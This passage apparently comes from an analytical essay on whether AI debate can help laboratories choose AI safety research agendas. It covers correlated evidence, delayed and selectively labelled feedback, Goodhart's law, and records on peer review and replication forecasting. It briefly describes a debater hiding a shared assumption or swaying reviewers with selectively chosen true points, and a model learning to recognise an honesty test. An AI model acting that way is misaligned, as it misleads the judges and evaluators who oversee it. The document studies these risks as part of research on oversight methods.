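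Existing protocols would tend to reject Alice's case for such an agenda, even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. That is sensible when Alice claims that a piece of code is correct, because the developer can decline to use it. But a laboratory that rejects the case for one agenda spends the year on the other, which may be no safer. It could run a second debate in which a debater has to prove the case for the other agenda, but both cases might fail.

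Finally, the truth may depend on experiments nobody has run. More computing power helps a debater count primes because the definition of a prime fixes the answer, but the description of an interpretability project doesn't fix its result in the same way. The guarantee for an honest prover also assumes that she can answer every part correctly, and no debater knows whether an untested tool will work. Barnes and Christiano thought that even when an expert has good grounds for confidence, those grounds often come from experience and can't be written out as steps a layperson could check.

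A defender of debate could reasonably change the question to "on present evidence, is agenda A the better bet?" Debaters can argue about that today, and the judge can answer with a probability, but to reach it the judge has to combine many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Ten arguments with one shared assumption

Suppose the judge starts with even odds between agendas A and B and hears ten arguments, all of which favour A. Each argument had a 0.75 chance of favouring A if A is better and a 0.25 chance if B is better, so each favours A by 3 to 1. If the arguments are independent, the judge multiplies these ratios and gets odds of 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of A.

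Now suppose the ten arguments are ten successful audits with an interpretability tool, and all of them assume that the tool's explanations are faithful. There is a 20% chance that this is false, whichever agenda is better. In that case, each audit has a 0.75 chance of looking favourable to A regardless. The calculation becomes:

- If A is better, the chance of ten favourable arguments is 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.0563, whether or not the assumption holds.
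- If B is better, the chance is 0.8 × 0.25¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.0113. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, where the assumption is false.
- The odds in favour of A are 0.0563 / 0.0113, or about 5 to 1.

The judge's confidence in A should be about 83%, whereas it would be 99.998% if the audits were independent. More audits of the same kind would hardly help, because the first three already bring the odds to about 4.4 to 1 and no number of them can push the odds past 5 to 1. Testing the assumption that the explanations are faithful would be far more useful. If they are, the odds would be 59,049 to 1, and if not, the audits would provide no evidence about which agenda is better.

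Bowkis and colleagues illustrated their objection about correlated evidence with a similar case, in which ten papers each suggest that the next model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

Checking the arguments one at a time doesn't solve the problem. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack overstated ones. Because of the doubtful assumption, each audit on its own favours A by only about 2.1 to 1, and an opponent could correct all ten figures to match. Multiplying the corrected figures still gives about 2,000 to 1. The remaining error comes from treating the audits as independent, so the judge would not find it by examining any single audit.

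*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note by a newcomer to the field, applies the same reasoning to prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had shown that a claim has a stable breakdown if enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgement it needs. They acknowledged that asking the judge more questions can't establish independence. The note shows that even a small correlation can leave too little independent evidence. If the errors in each pair of pieces have a correlation of 0.01, any number of pieces is worth at most about 100 independent ones by a standard measure.

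Debaters can represent the connection. Barnes and Christiano required them to give each probability on the assumption that their opponent's earlier claims were true. If Bob knew about the shared assumption, he could then explain that, after nine favourable audits, the tenth had about a 75% chance of being favourable even if B were better, so it would add almost no evidence. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can also give probabilities for every combination of answers. This quickly takes a lot of computation, because ten yes-or-no parts have 1,024 combinations, and the proven limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of more than a billion.

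An opposing debater would often bring up the shared assumption. If the reward depends on the judge's final probability, Bob gains a lot by raising the probability of B from 1 in 59,050 to 1 in 6. He gains less if the judge only names a winner, because A is still ahead at 5 to 1. To win, he would have to show that the assumption is probably false or find other evidence for B.

Bob also has to notice the assumption, which is less likely if he and Alice are copies of one model. If the case for B depends on the same assumption, he may prefer not to mention it. If he does mention it, the judge has to decide how likely it is to be false. Alice might put that probability at 2%, which would allow odds of nearly 50 to 1, while Bob might put it at 60%, which would limit them to less than 2 to 1. An opponent can turn a hidden error into an open disagreement, which is an improvement, but the verdict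 may then depend on a probability that nobody can look up.

### Are the parts easier to judge than the whole?

Defenders of debate can accept much of this criticism. A laboratory has to choose an agenda somehow, and the head of research already makes these judgements without help. Defenders reply that breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, which Bowkis and colleagues accept.

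The judge's accuracy in a debate depends on which part of the question the judge decides. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time on the whole question, 80% of the time on three of its parts, and 55% of the time on the fourth. The average for the parts is about 74%, which is higher than 60%, but a debater with a bad case will try to steer the debate towards the fourth part or put the false claim there. A test of debate should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on the parts that dishonest debaters choose, as well as the average.

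Researchers could run such a test on finished projects whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues recommend such projects as a source of known answers. The best cases would be studies that tried two methods on the same problem, because their results show which method worked better. One group of judges would predict the better method from the two proposals. Another would judge debates that broke the question into parts, with some debaters assigned to defend the worse method. Decomposition would have helped if the second group's final answers were more accurate, including in debates where the side defending the worse method had the most control over how the question was divided.

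A second experiment could test how well debate handles correlated evidence. Some judges would see ten reports based on separate datasets, and others would see ten reports that all relied on one dataset with a possible fault. The debaters would know where the data came from, but the judges would not. If the debate worked, the judges whose reports shared a dataset would end up much less confident. If both groups were similarly confident, either the opponent had failed to expose the connection or the judges had not understood how much it mattered.

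For a real research agenda with no known answer, a laboratory could at least ask several experts to judge the whole question and then each part separately. If they disagreed about the crucial parts as much as about the whole, breaking up the question would not have made it easier. Closer agreement on those parts would suggest that it had, but this is weaker evidence because the experts may all be making the same mistake.

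## Statistical limits: late, rare and one-sided feedback on research decisions

A bank can train a model to judge loan applications because it has thousands of old loans and knows which borrowers repaid. A laboratory that wants to train or even evaluate a judge of research directions has no comparable record. Outcomes are few, take years to appear and depend partly on luck, and nobody learns what the rejected option would have produced. Solving one of these problems often doesn't solve the others.

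### Delay

Some research proves valuable only after the people who chose it have died. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for such cases. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year it appeared to its citations in its best year, and measured how far its actual citations fell below that line. The papers furthest below the line are called sleeping beauties. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption ranked first. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002, as did those of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, now a standard statistical method.

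These are extreme cases, and most papers get most of their attention early. But Ke and colleagues found that delay varies continuously between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. Among the 1,000 most delayed papers, about 80% drew at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines, so experts in a paper's own field may struggle to foresee its value. Late citations don't always mean late recognition, though. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics is on the list, and its citations took off in 1994, but Niels Bohr published a reply to it within months.

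Medical researchers often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on these delays and found that few were comparable, because they measured between different start and end points. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) examined the article that most people cite for the figure. That article's analysis found an average of 15.6 years from a landmark study to 50% clinical use, including 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks.

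Lags in AI are probably shorter. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) studied 1,747 papers on topics such as fairness and privacy. The small share that had a practical effect took about one year to reach code repositories and up to eight to reach patents. Five years is therefore a reasonable guess for the lag on a research agenda, though a single experiment may give an answer in days.

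Delay also biases the early record toward successes. Morris and colleagues cite a review in which clinical trials with positive results took four to five years to reach publication, while trials with negative or null results took six to eight. Anyone who scored a judge after five years would see many of its successes and few of its failures. By then, the developer would also have replaced the AI judge several times, so the score would apply to a system no longer in use.

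### How many decisions it takes

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its judge picks the better of two directions more often than a coin would. It uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, so it would credit a coin with skill at most 5% of the time. It also wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting real skill. If the judge's true accuracy is p, the number of resolved decisions it needs is roughly

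n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. A judge who is right 55% of the time needs about 615 resolved decisions, and one who is right 60% of the time needs about 150.

A laboratory with ten teams that each choose a direction once a year would need about 62 years to make 615 such decisions, and another five to learn how the last ones turned out. If the teams' projects shared an assumption, their outcomes would be correlated, and the laboratory would need even more decisions.

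Finding out whether debate improves the judge's accuracy takes even longer. To detect a rise from 55% accuracy with consultancy to 60% with debate, the laboratory would need about 1,200 decisions for each method. If it tried both methods on the same decisions and they gave different answers on a fifth of those decisions, about 490 would be enough.

A laboratory can act before it has a significant result. If the judge is right in 30 of the first 50 decisions, that record is about 2.7 times as likely from a judge with 60% accuracy as from one guessing at random, which is weak evidence but better than none. At ten decisions a year, with a five-year wait for each outcome, the laboratory would have this evidence after ten years.

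Funders of small projects have much more data. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications in its 2025–26 round of small research grants. Three such rounds would produce over 700 outcomes. But each grant is worth at most £10,000 and lasts no more than two years, so a good record of choosing them may be weak evidence of skill at choosing a research agenda.

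A judge's accuracy can also be misleading, because some decisions matter far more than others. If one project in 50 produces most of the value, a laboratory that makes ten decisions a year will consider such a project about once every five years. A judge who rejected that project and was right about the other 49 would be 98% accurate but would lose most of the value.

### Luck and misread outcomes

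A good research decision can still turn out badly. Suppose direction A has a 60% chance of success and direction B has an independent 40% chance. A perfect judge always picks A. If the laboratory could run both, only A would succeed 36% of the time, only B would succeed 16% of the time, and the rest of the time they would tie, with both succeeding or both failing. Leaving out the ties, a perfect judge would look right only 69% of the time.

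People can also misread the outcome, since experts disagree about which finished research was good. If they identify the better direction 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the judge's, a judge that is right 60% of the time will appear to be right 56% of the time. The laboratory then needs nearly three times as many decisions to test the judge. The years below assume ten decisions a year and a five-year wait for the last outcome.

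| Judge's true accuracy | Decisions needed | Years | Decisions needed if a fifth of the labels are wrong | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 615 | 67 | 1,715 | 177 |
| 60% | 150 | 20 | 430 | 48 |
| 70% | 37 | 9 | 105 | 16 |

### The option nobody ran

Waiting longer does not reveal what a rejected project would have achieved. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name and uses bail as an example. Only defendants whom a judge releases can fail to return to court, so the recorded outcomes do not come from a random sample of defendants.

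D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when the AI system recommended refusing a loan that a human officer had approved, but there was no record when it recommended approving a loan that the officer had refused.

Suppose a research foundation receives 100 proposals, funds 20, and later counts 12 of those as successes. Researchers then ask an AI judge to choose 20 from the same 100 without seeing the outcomes. It picks 12 that the foundation funded, of which 9 succeeded, and 8 that the foundation rejected. Nobody knows how those 8 would have turned out, so the AI judge's success rate could be anywhere from 45%, if all of them would have failed, to 85%, if all would have succeeded. The foundation's rate was 60%, so the data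 can't show which of them chose better.

Results from similar funded projects may be a poor substitute for the missing outcomes of rejected ones. D'Amour warns that human decision-makers may have relied on things they never wrote down, so the rejected cases may differ in ways the data doesn't capture. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even without such hidden information. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree, but this is risky in research because a whole field may consistently reject a good idea.

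Choosing between agendas is also harder than lending because the rejected option matters. A lender knows its own result when it refuses a loan, since there is no loan to default on. A laboratory that chooses interpretability over deception tests can't say which was better without knowing what both would have produced. Strictly, such a decision never resolves unless somebody else pursues the other option, so 615 is a best case.

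### Proxy signals and Goodhart's law

Laboratories and funders therefore rely on proxies, early measurable stand-ins for value. Even a weak proxy can help score a judge if there is enough data. If a proxy identifies the better project 70% of the time, showing that a judge with 60% accuracy beats chance takes about 960 comparisons, rather than the 150 needed when the better project is known. Thousands of citation counts are easy to collect. But this calculation assumes that the proxy and the judge make unrelated mistakes. If both favour fashionable topics, the judge will look better than it is.

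Rewarding debaters or judges on a proxy also leads to Goodhart's law, where a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Citations are subject to regressional Goodhart, the mildest form of Goodhart's law, in which picking the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose each project's citation score is its true value plus random noise of equal variance. Measured in standard deviations of true value, the highest-scoring of 100 projects would typically score about 3.5 above average and have a true value about 1.8 above average, which is still excellent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, treats this form as the easiest to correct, because evaluators can discount high scores.

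That remedy is weaker when the gap between measure and goal is occasionally enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of pushing the measure higher depends on how often such gaps occur. It can stop helping the goal or even harm it. A few papers collect a huge share of all citations, so fashion and timing could well produce gaps of this kind.

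Citations also illustrate causal Goodhart, in which acting on the measure changes its link to the goal. If fifty researchers enter a field because of a debate's verdict, they will cite the field's papers whether or not the work is valuable.

The danger with benchmark gains is extremal Goodhart, where a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to an instrument that gives false readings when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A training method that raises a model's honesty score from 60% to 75% may well have made the model more honest, but one that raises it to 99% may have taught the model to recognise the test.

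Short-term replication, in which somebody soon repeats an experiment and gets the same result, suggests that a finding is real but not that it matters. Findings that everyone expected usually replicate, so a debater rewarded for replication can win by recommending projects with predictable results. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this kind of response to an incentive as adversarial Goodhart and call it a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

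Reviewers' ratings arrive within weeks, but they are the easiest proxy for a debater to influence, because they are the opinions the debater is trying to change. It can do this without lying, by selecting true points that reviewers tend to overvalue.

An opposing debater could expose all of this while the judge is trying to assess value. The objection stops working once the developer scores the judge on a proxy such as citations, because hearing that a project "will attract many citations and teach us nothing" then gives the judge a reason to pick it.

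### When experience produces skill

Some people make good judgements that they can't fully explain. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuition, although Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement and Klein the successes of experts. The environment must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn them. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care, where both conditions hold, detect infections before blood tests do. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet both conditions, and the experts in Philip Tetlock's research forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

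Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has the skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He still felt that he understood each candidate even after statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

Kahneman and Klein thought that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Research taste is probably uneven in the same way. A researcher who runs several experiments a week can learn which experiments tend to work, but may choose only five or six agendas in a career.

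People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands afterwards, so he infected the next patient and made his own predictions come true. A head of research who predicts that an agenda will succeed, and gives it the best people and the most computing power, may likewise help make the prediction come true.

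### Ways to get better feedback

A funder could learn what it is missing by funding some rejected proposals at random. Several funders already use lotteries, including the European Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation, but *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that most draw only from proposals above a quality threshold. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) describes a lottery that the foundation introduced for junior fellowships, which focuses on proposals near the funding line. These lotteries can show whether a judge ranks strong or borderline proposals well, but they provide no outcomes for proposals that reviewers firmly rejected.

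Extending the draw to those proposals would displace others that reviewers preferred. If a scheme the size of the British Academy's set aside a tenth of its awards for this, it would fund about 24 rejected proposals per round and need six rounds to collect 150 outcomes. A laboratory with ten teams would have to give up a tenth of its research capacity to learn about one rejected direction a year.

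D'Amour explains a statistical method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that suggests a cheaper design. A funder could randomly assign proposals to two panels with different standards and let each panel choose which of its proposals to fund. From the more permissive panel's choices, the funder would learn the outcomes of some proposals that the stricter panel would have rejected, which narrows the range of uncertainty about an AI judge. The funder doesn't have to support projects that both panels would reject, but those projects stay untested.

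Backtesting avoids the wait by giving an AI judge old proposals whose outcomes it has never seen and comparing its choices with what happened. This could supply hundreds of decisions at once, though only for projects that somebody funded. Outcomes that took years to emerge are also hard to hide from the judge. To test a model fairly on the five-year results of decisions made in 2021, developers would need one whose training data ended around 2021, and such models are far weaker than current ones. They could train a new model only on older text, but that would be expensive. Using current models restricts the test to recent outcomes, which favours research that produces results quickly. Human judges who followed the field can't take the test because they remember what happened.

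The last option is to train on decisions that resolve quickly and hope that the skill transfers. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments a month could collect 615 outcomes in just over six months. Bowkis and colleagues describe, for example, training a model to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, in the hope that it learns to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They warn that such training is only as good as the evaluations. Human expertise doesn't always transfer even between similar tasks. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

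A laboratory could test in stages whether a judge's accuracy transfers to decisions that take longer to resolve. It would train the judge on decisions that resolve within a month, then score it on decisions that take six months, and later on ones that take two years. If the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the wait grew, the laboratory would have good reason not to trust it with a five-year agenda. If accuracy did not fall, the laboratory would still be extrapolating from two years to five, but it would have some evidence for doing so.

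## Records of peer review: how well experts predict research impact

For decades, research funders and scientific conferences have asked experts to pick promising work, and some have kept enough records to check how well the experts chose. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has reviewers' scores and later citations for more than 100,000 grants. Such records provide a human baseline for AI debate. A judge who hears two AI debaters argue over a research direction should at least choose better than experts who read and score the proposals.

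### Reliability and predictive validity

Reliability is how closely different reviewers' scores for the same proposal agree. Predictive validity is how closely better scores go with better results later. Reviewers who share a mistaken theory can be reliable and still predict badly. Unreliable reviewers have more trouble predicting well, because a score that depends heavily on who gave it can't depend much on the proposal.

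Researchers often measure reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. If that share is r for a single reviewer, it rises to nr / (1 + (n − 1)r) for the average of n independent reviewers. The square root of that reliability is the highest correlation the average score can have with an outcome. With r = 0.2 and three reviewers, reliability is 0.43 and the highest possible correlation is about 0.65.

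### Do reviewers agree?

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application. AI could provide that many reviews cheaply, but the estimate of 8 to 14 assumes that reviewers make independent errors, which copies of one model would not.

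Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, so retraining or replacing the harsh ones would change little. Most of it depended on the particular pairing of reviewer and application. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject also disagreed roughly 15% more than average, possibly because they noticed more issues on which informed people differ.

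Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) report the most pessimistic result in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications and found no agreement among them, and an application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research.

But NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, some after revision, so the reviewers were trying to rank proposals that were all fairly good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed that a sample like this can easily produce a reliability estimate of zero even when reviewers agree reasonably well over the full range of applications. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, good and bad, they estimated reliability above 0.6. Similarly, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found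 that, in another set of applications, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best.

A narrow range of quality among proposals can't explain all the disagreement. When 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had rejected, they still agreed little. But *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reported high agreement among reviewers of applications to a European Union programme, even before any discussion.

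Conferences can test how consistent peer review is by sending the same papers to two committees. In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, did this with a tenth of its submissions, and the committees disagreed about 25.9% of them. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference and found disagreement on 23%. Because both committees rejected most papers, this meant that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The committees were far from consistent, but their agreement was well above chance. Two committees that each accepted 23% of the papers at random would have disagreed on about 35% of them, and about three-quarters of the accepted list would have changed.

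*The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees using a model of decisions at ICLR, another machine learning conference. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated committees disagreed about as often as the real ones had in 2021, so ordinary variation between reviewers may be enough to explain the real committees' disagreement.

### Do good scores predict results?

The original 2015 analysis of NIH's records covered 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives each application a percentile score, and lower scores are better. The analysis compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. Grants with scores about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers among the most cited 1%. Reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that the applicants'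 CVs could not have told them.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because by then NIH rarely funded grants with worse scores. The scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. In random pairs of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

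These findings are compatible. In the original analysis, the average grant received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 43 citations, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, which explains less than 1% of the variation in citations. Scores therefore help predict the average for a large group of grants but are of very little use for predicting how any single grant will do. A funder that awards thousands of grants can benefit from such a small effect, but a laboratory that chooses one agenda a year would hardly notice it. By the formula for testing a judge against a coin, the laboratory would need nearly 1,000 resolved decisions to detect an accuracy of 54%.

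Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, averaged the citations of all projects with the same review score in another biomedical programme. The scores accounted for 44% of the variation in these averages. This result looks much stronger, but the averaging removed most of the differences between individual projects.

They also found that 30% of the funded projects produced 89% of the citations. The NIH records give some evidence that reviewers can recognise exceptional projects. In the original analysis, scores were most informative among the very best applications. Grants with scores near zero averaged about 0.05 more papers in the most cited 0.1% than grants with scores near ten. The difference is small in absolute terms, but it doubled the average number of such papers per grant.

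### The missing rejected proposals

All these grant studies cover only funded projects, which makes scores seem less predictive than they are (a problem called range restriction).

Review scores can help a funder choose better projects and still look worthless when checked only against the projects it funded. Suppose a funder ranks 100 proposals by score. If it funded them all, 50% of the top 20 would succeed, 40% of the next 20, then 30%, 20% and 10%. The funder can afford only 20 projects. Choosing the top 20 would produce ten successes on average, compared with six if it chose at random, so the scores would raise the number of successes by two-thirds. But if the best ten funded projects each had a 52% chance of success and the other ten had 48%, an analyst comparing the two groups would expect 5.2 successes in one and 4.8 in the other.

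*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives an example from pilot training. Scores on a screening test had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the course, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

Range restriction probably affects the figures of Fang and colleagues too, since they studied only the top fifth of applications. The correlation between score and citations in their data was about 0.09. A standard correction raises it to about 0.19 for all applications, and raises the 54% to about 58%. These estimates are rough because the correction assumes bell-shaped data and a straight-line relationship, and citations are far from bell-shaped. They suggest that reviewers predict citations considerably better than the restricted data show, but are still far from reliable.

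Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at NIH, doubted that anyone could settle the matter with such data. NIH staff had chosen about 15% of the funded applications in the sample over others with better scores because those applications seemed promising. Staff also negotiated changes to projects after the review, so a project's results could reflect a better plan than the one reviewers had scored. Lindner and Nakamura did not consider citations an adequate measure of scientific impact. They thought a proper test would require funding projects at random across the whole range of scores.

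### What happened to rejected papers

Papers are a better test than grant proposals of what reviewers miss, because a rejected paper is usually published elsewhere and can then be cited, while a rejected proposal often goes no further. However, papers report finished work, which is easier to judge than a plan.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers rejected by the 2014 NeurIPS conference, which they had chaired. Rejected papers with higher review scores went on to receive more citations, but scores and citations were unrelated among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The accepted papers covered a narrower range of quality, which may partly explain why their scores were unrelated to citations.

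Journals show a similar pattern. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that papers rejected by a journal of social simulation and later published in other journals averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for papers the journal published. Some of that gap could come from the journal's readership. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reduces this problem by comparing rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually accepted them. The rejected papers received about 40% as many citations as the median paper there.

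Averages like these can hide serious mistakes. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Papers with worse reviews received fewer citations, but the journals rejected the 14 papers that later became the most cited, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. These journals accept so few manuscripts that a random choice might also have missed all 14, but a judge skilled at spotting the most important work should have caught some of them.

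### Does discussion make reviewers more accurate?

Many funders have reviewers discuss proposals before giving final scores. This discussion is the closest human counterpart to AI debate. At NIH, three assigned reviewers score an application and present their views to a panel, which discusses the application before everyone gives a final score.

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recreated this process with 42 reviewers in four panels that drew on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. On the measure of agreement below, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

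| Scores compared | Average agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Pier and colleagues found that discussion made scores more similar within each panel but more different between panels. They had expected the panels to converge. Before discussion, the assigned reviewers on three panels gave one application average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). After discussion, the same panels gave it final scores of 20, 29 and 50 on NIH's scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst).

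Recordings of the meetings suggest one reason. NIH's scale leaves reviewers to decide how "outstanding" differs from "exceptional", and each panel worked out its own meaning. In one exchange, three reviewers had all settled on a 4. The chair remarked that 4 was a very good score for an application with such serious problems, and within moments all three had changed to 5, though nobody had mentioned a new fact about the research.

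Pier and colleagues did not compare the scores with the results of the research, so their study does not measure accuracy directly. But if discussion had moved every panel closer to the truth, the panels should also have moved closer to one another. The evidence that they moved apart is modest, because the comparison of score ranges used only 12 applications and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A separate experiment in Finland supports the finding that the panels did not converge. Pier and colleagues report that Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications, and that discussion did not make the scores more reliable.

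Hesselberg and colleagues warn against treating agreement after a meeting as a sign of quality. Reviewers may agree because somebody made a good point, or because somebody senior spoke first.

Discussion could still be useful in ways these comparisons miss. *Meetings that matter* (Oxley, 2025) found that panellists who expected a discussion reviewed proposals more systematically beforehand, partly to protect their reputations. An AI debater that expects an opponent has a similar incentive to check its case. But the meeting itself often has little direct effect on funding. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

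### Lotteries as a baseline

If reviewers can reject weak proposals but can barely rank the good ones, a funder might save effort by drawing lots among the good ones. Fang and colleagues proposed that reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that NIH choose among them at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

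Choosing grants by lottery sacrifices some impact even when scores predict it poorly. Suppose NIH can fund half of the top 20%. Choosing the half with the better scores improves the average score by about five percentile points over a random draw. Fang and colleagues found about 9.6 fewer citations for each point by which a score was worse, so the better-scored half would receive about 48 more citations per grant than a random draw, or roughly 16% of the average. The original analysis, which adjusted for the applicants' records and the year, implies about 8%. A large funder may well find a gain of that size worth the reviewers' time.

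The scores are even less informative near the funding line. In *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues note that agreement between reviewers is especially low there. They developed a ranking method for the Swiss National Science Foundation that accounts for the uncertainty. A funder that knows which proposals it can't tell apart can limit the lottery to those.

A lottery is also a useful baseline for testing debate. A laboratory could ask its researchers to rule out the agendas with obvious flaws and then draw lots among the rest. If debate doesn't choose better agendas than this method, the laboratory can skip the debate.

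### What strong debaters could add

Reviewers may predict poorly because they overlook information or because the results depend on events that nobody could have foreseen. Debaters can help only with overlooked information. In the panels that Pier and colleagues recreated, reviewers spent about 15 minutes discussing each application. An AI debater could check whether a similar project had already failed. But we can't separate missed information from luck in the NIH data, so reviewers' weak record doesn't show how much better predictions could be.

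Finding more flaws would not be enough by itself. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that reviewers in the 2018 experiment had no shared way to turn the number of weaknesses into a score, which surprised the researchers. Debate has an advantage because the judge compares two options directly and doesn't need a numerical scale, but the judge must still decide whether a small sample in one proposal matters more than a vague hypothesis in the other.

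The results on panels don't transfer directly to debate either. Panellists can give way to a colleague without penalty, as the three reviewers did when the chair questioned their score. A debater with an assigned side loses if it gives way, so the judge is more likely to hear the opposing case to the end. Judges of separate debates could still disagree, as separate panels do. A debate of the kind Irving and colleagues proposed follows a single line of argument, so two debates about the same agendas might follow different lines and lead their judges to opposite conclusions.

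A laboratory could test for this without waiting years for results. It would ask ten judges which of two agendas is better, put each judge through a separate debate on the question, and ask again, repeating this for several dozen pairs of agendas. If the judges agreed less after the debates than before, the debates would be adding noise. If they agreed more, they might all have learned something true or all heard the same persuasive mistake, and the laboratory would have to backtest some of the debates on completed projects to find out which.

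## Forecasting studies: markets and surveys on which findings replicate

Peer reviewers may look like poor forecasters partly because citations are a noisy outcome. Replication is a clearer outcome to forecast. A new team repeats a published study, usually with more participants, and normally counts the replication as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Since 2012, researchers have asked other scientists to forecast these results. Across four large projects in psychology, economics and social science, the scientists' collective bets were right 73% of the time.

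### How a replication market works

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) set up markets on 44 psychology findings. Each share paid $1 if the finding replicated and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a share costs 40 cents and a trader thinks the finding has a 60% chance of replicating. If she buys, she has a 60% chance of gaining 60 cents and a 40% chance of losing 40 cents, for an expected profit of 20 cents.

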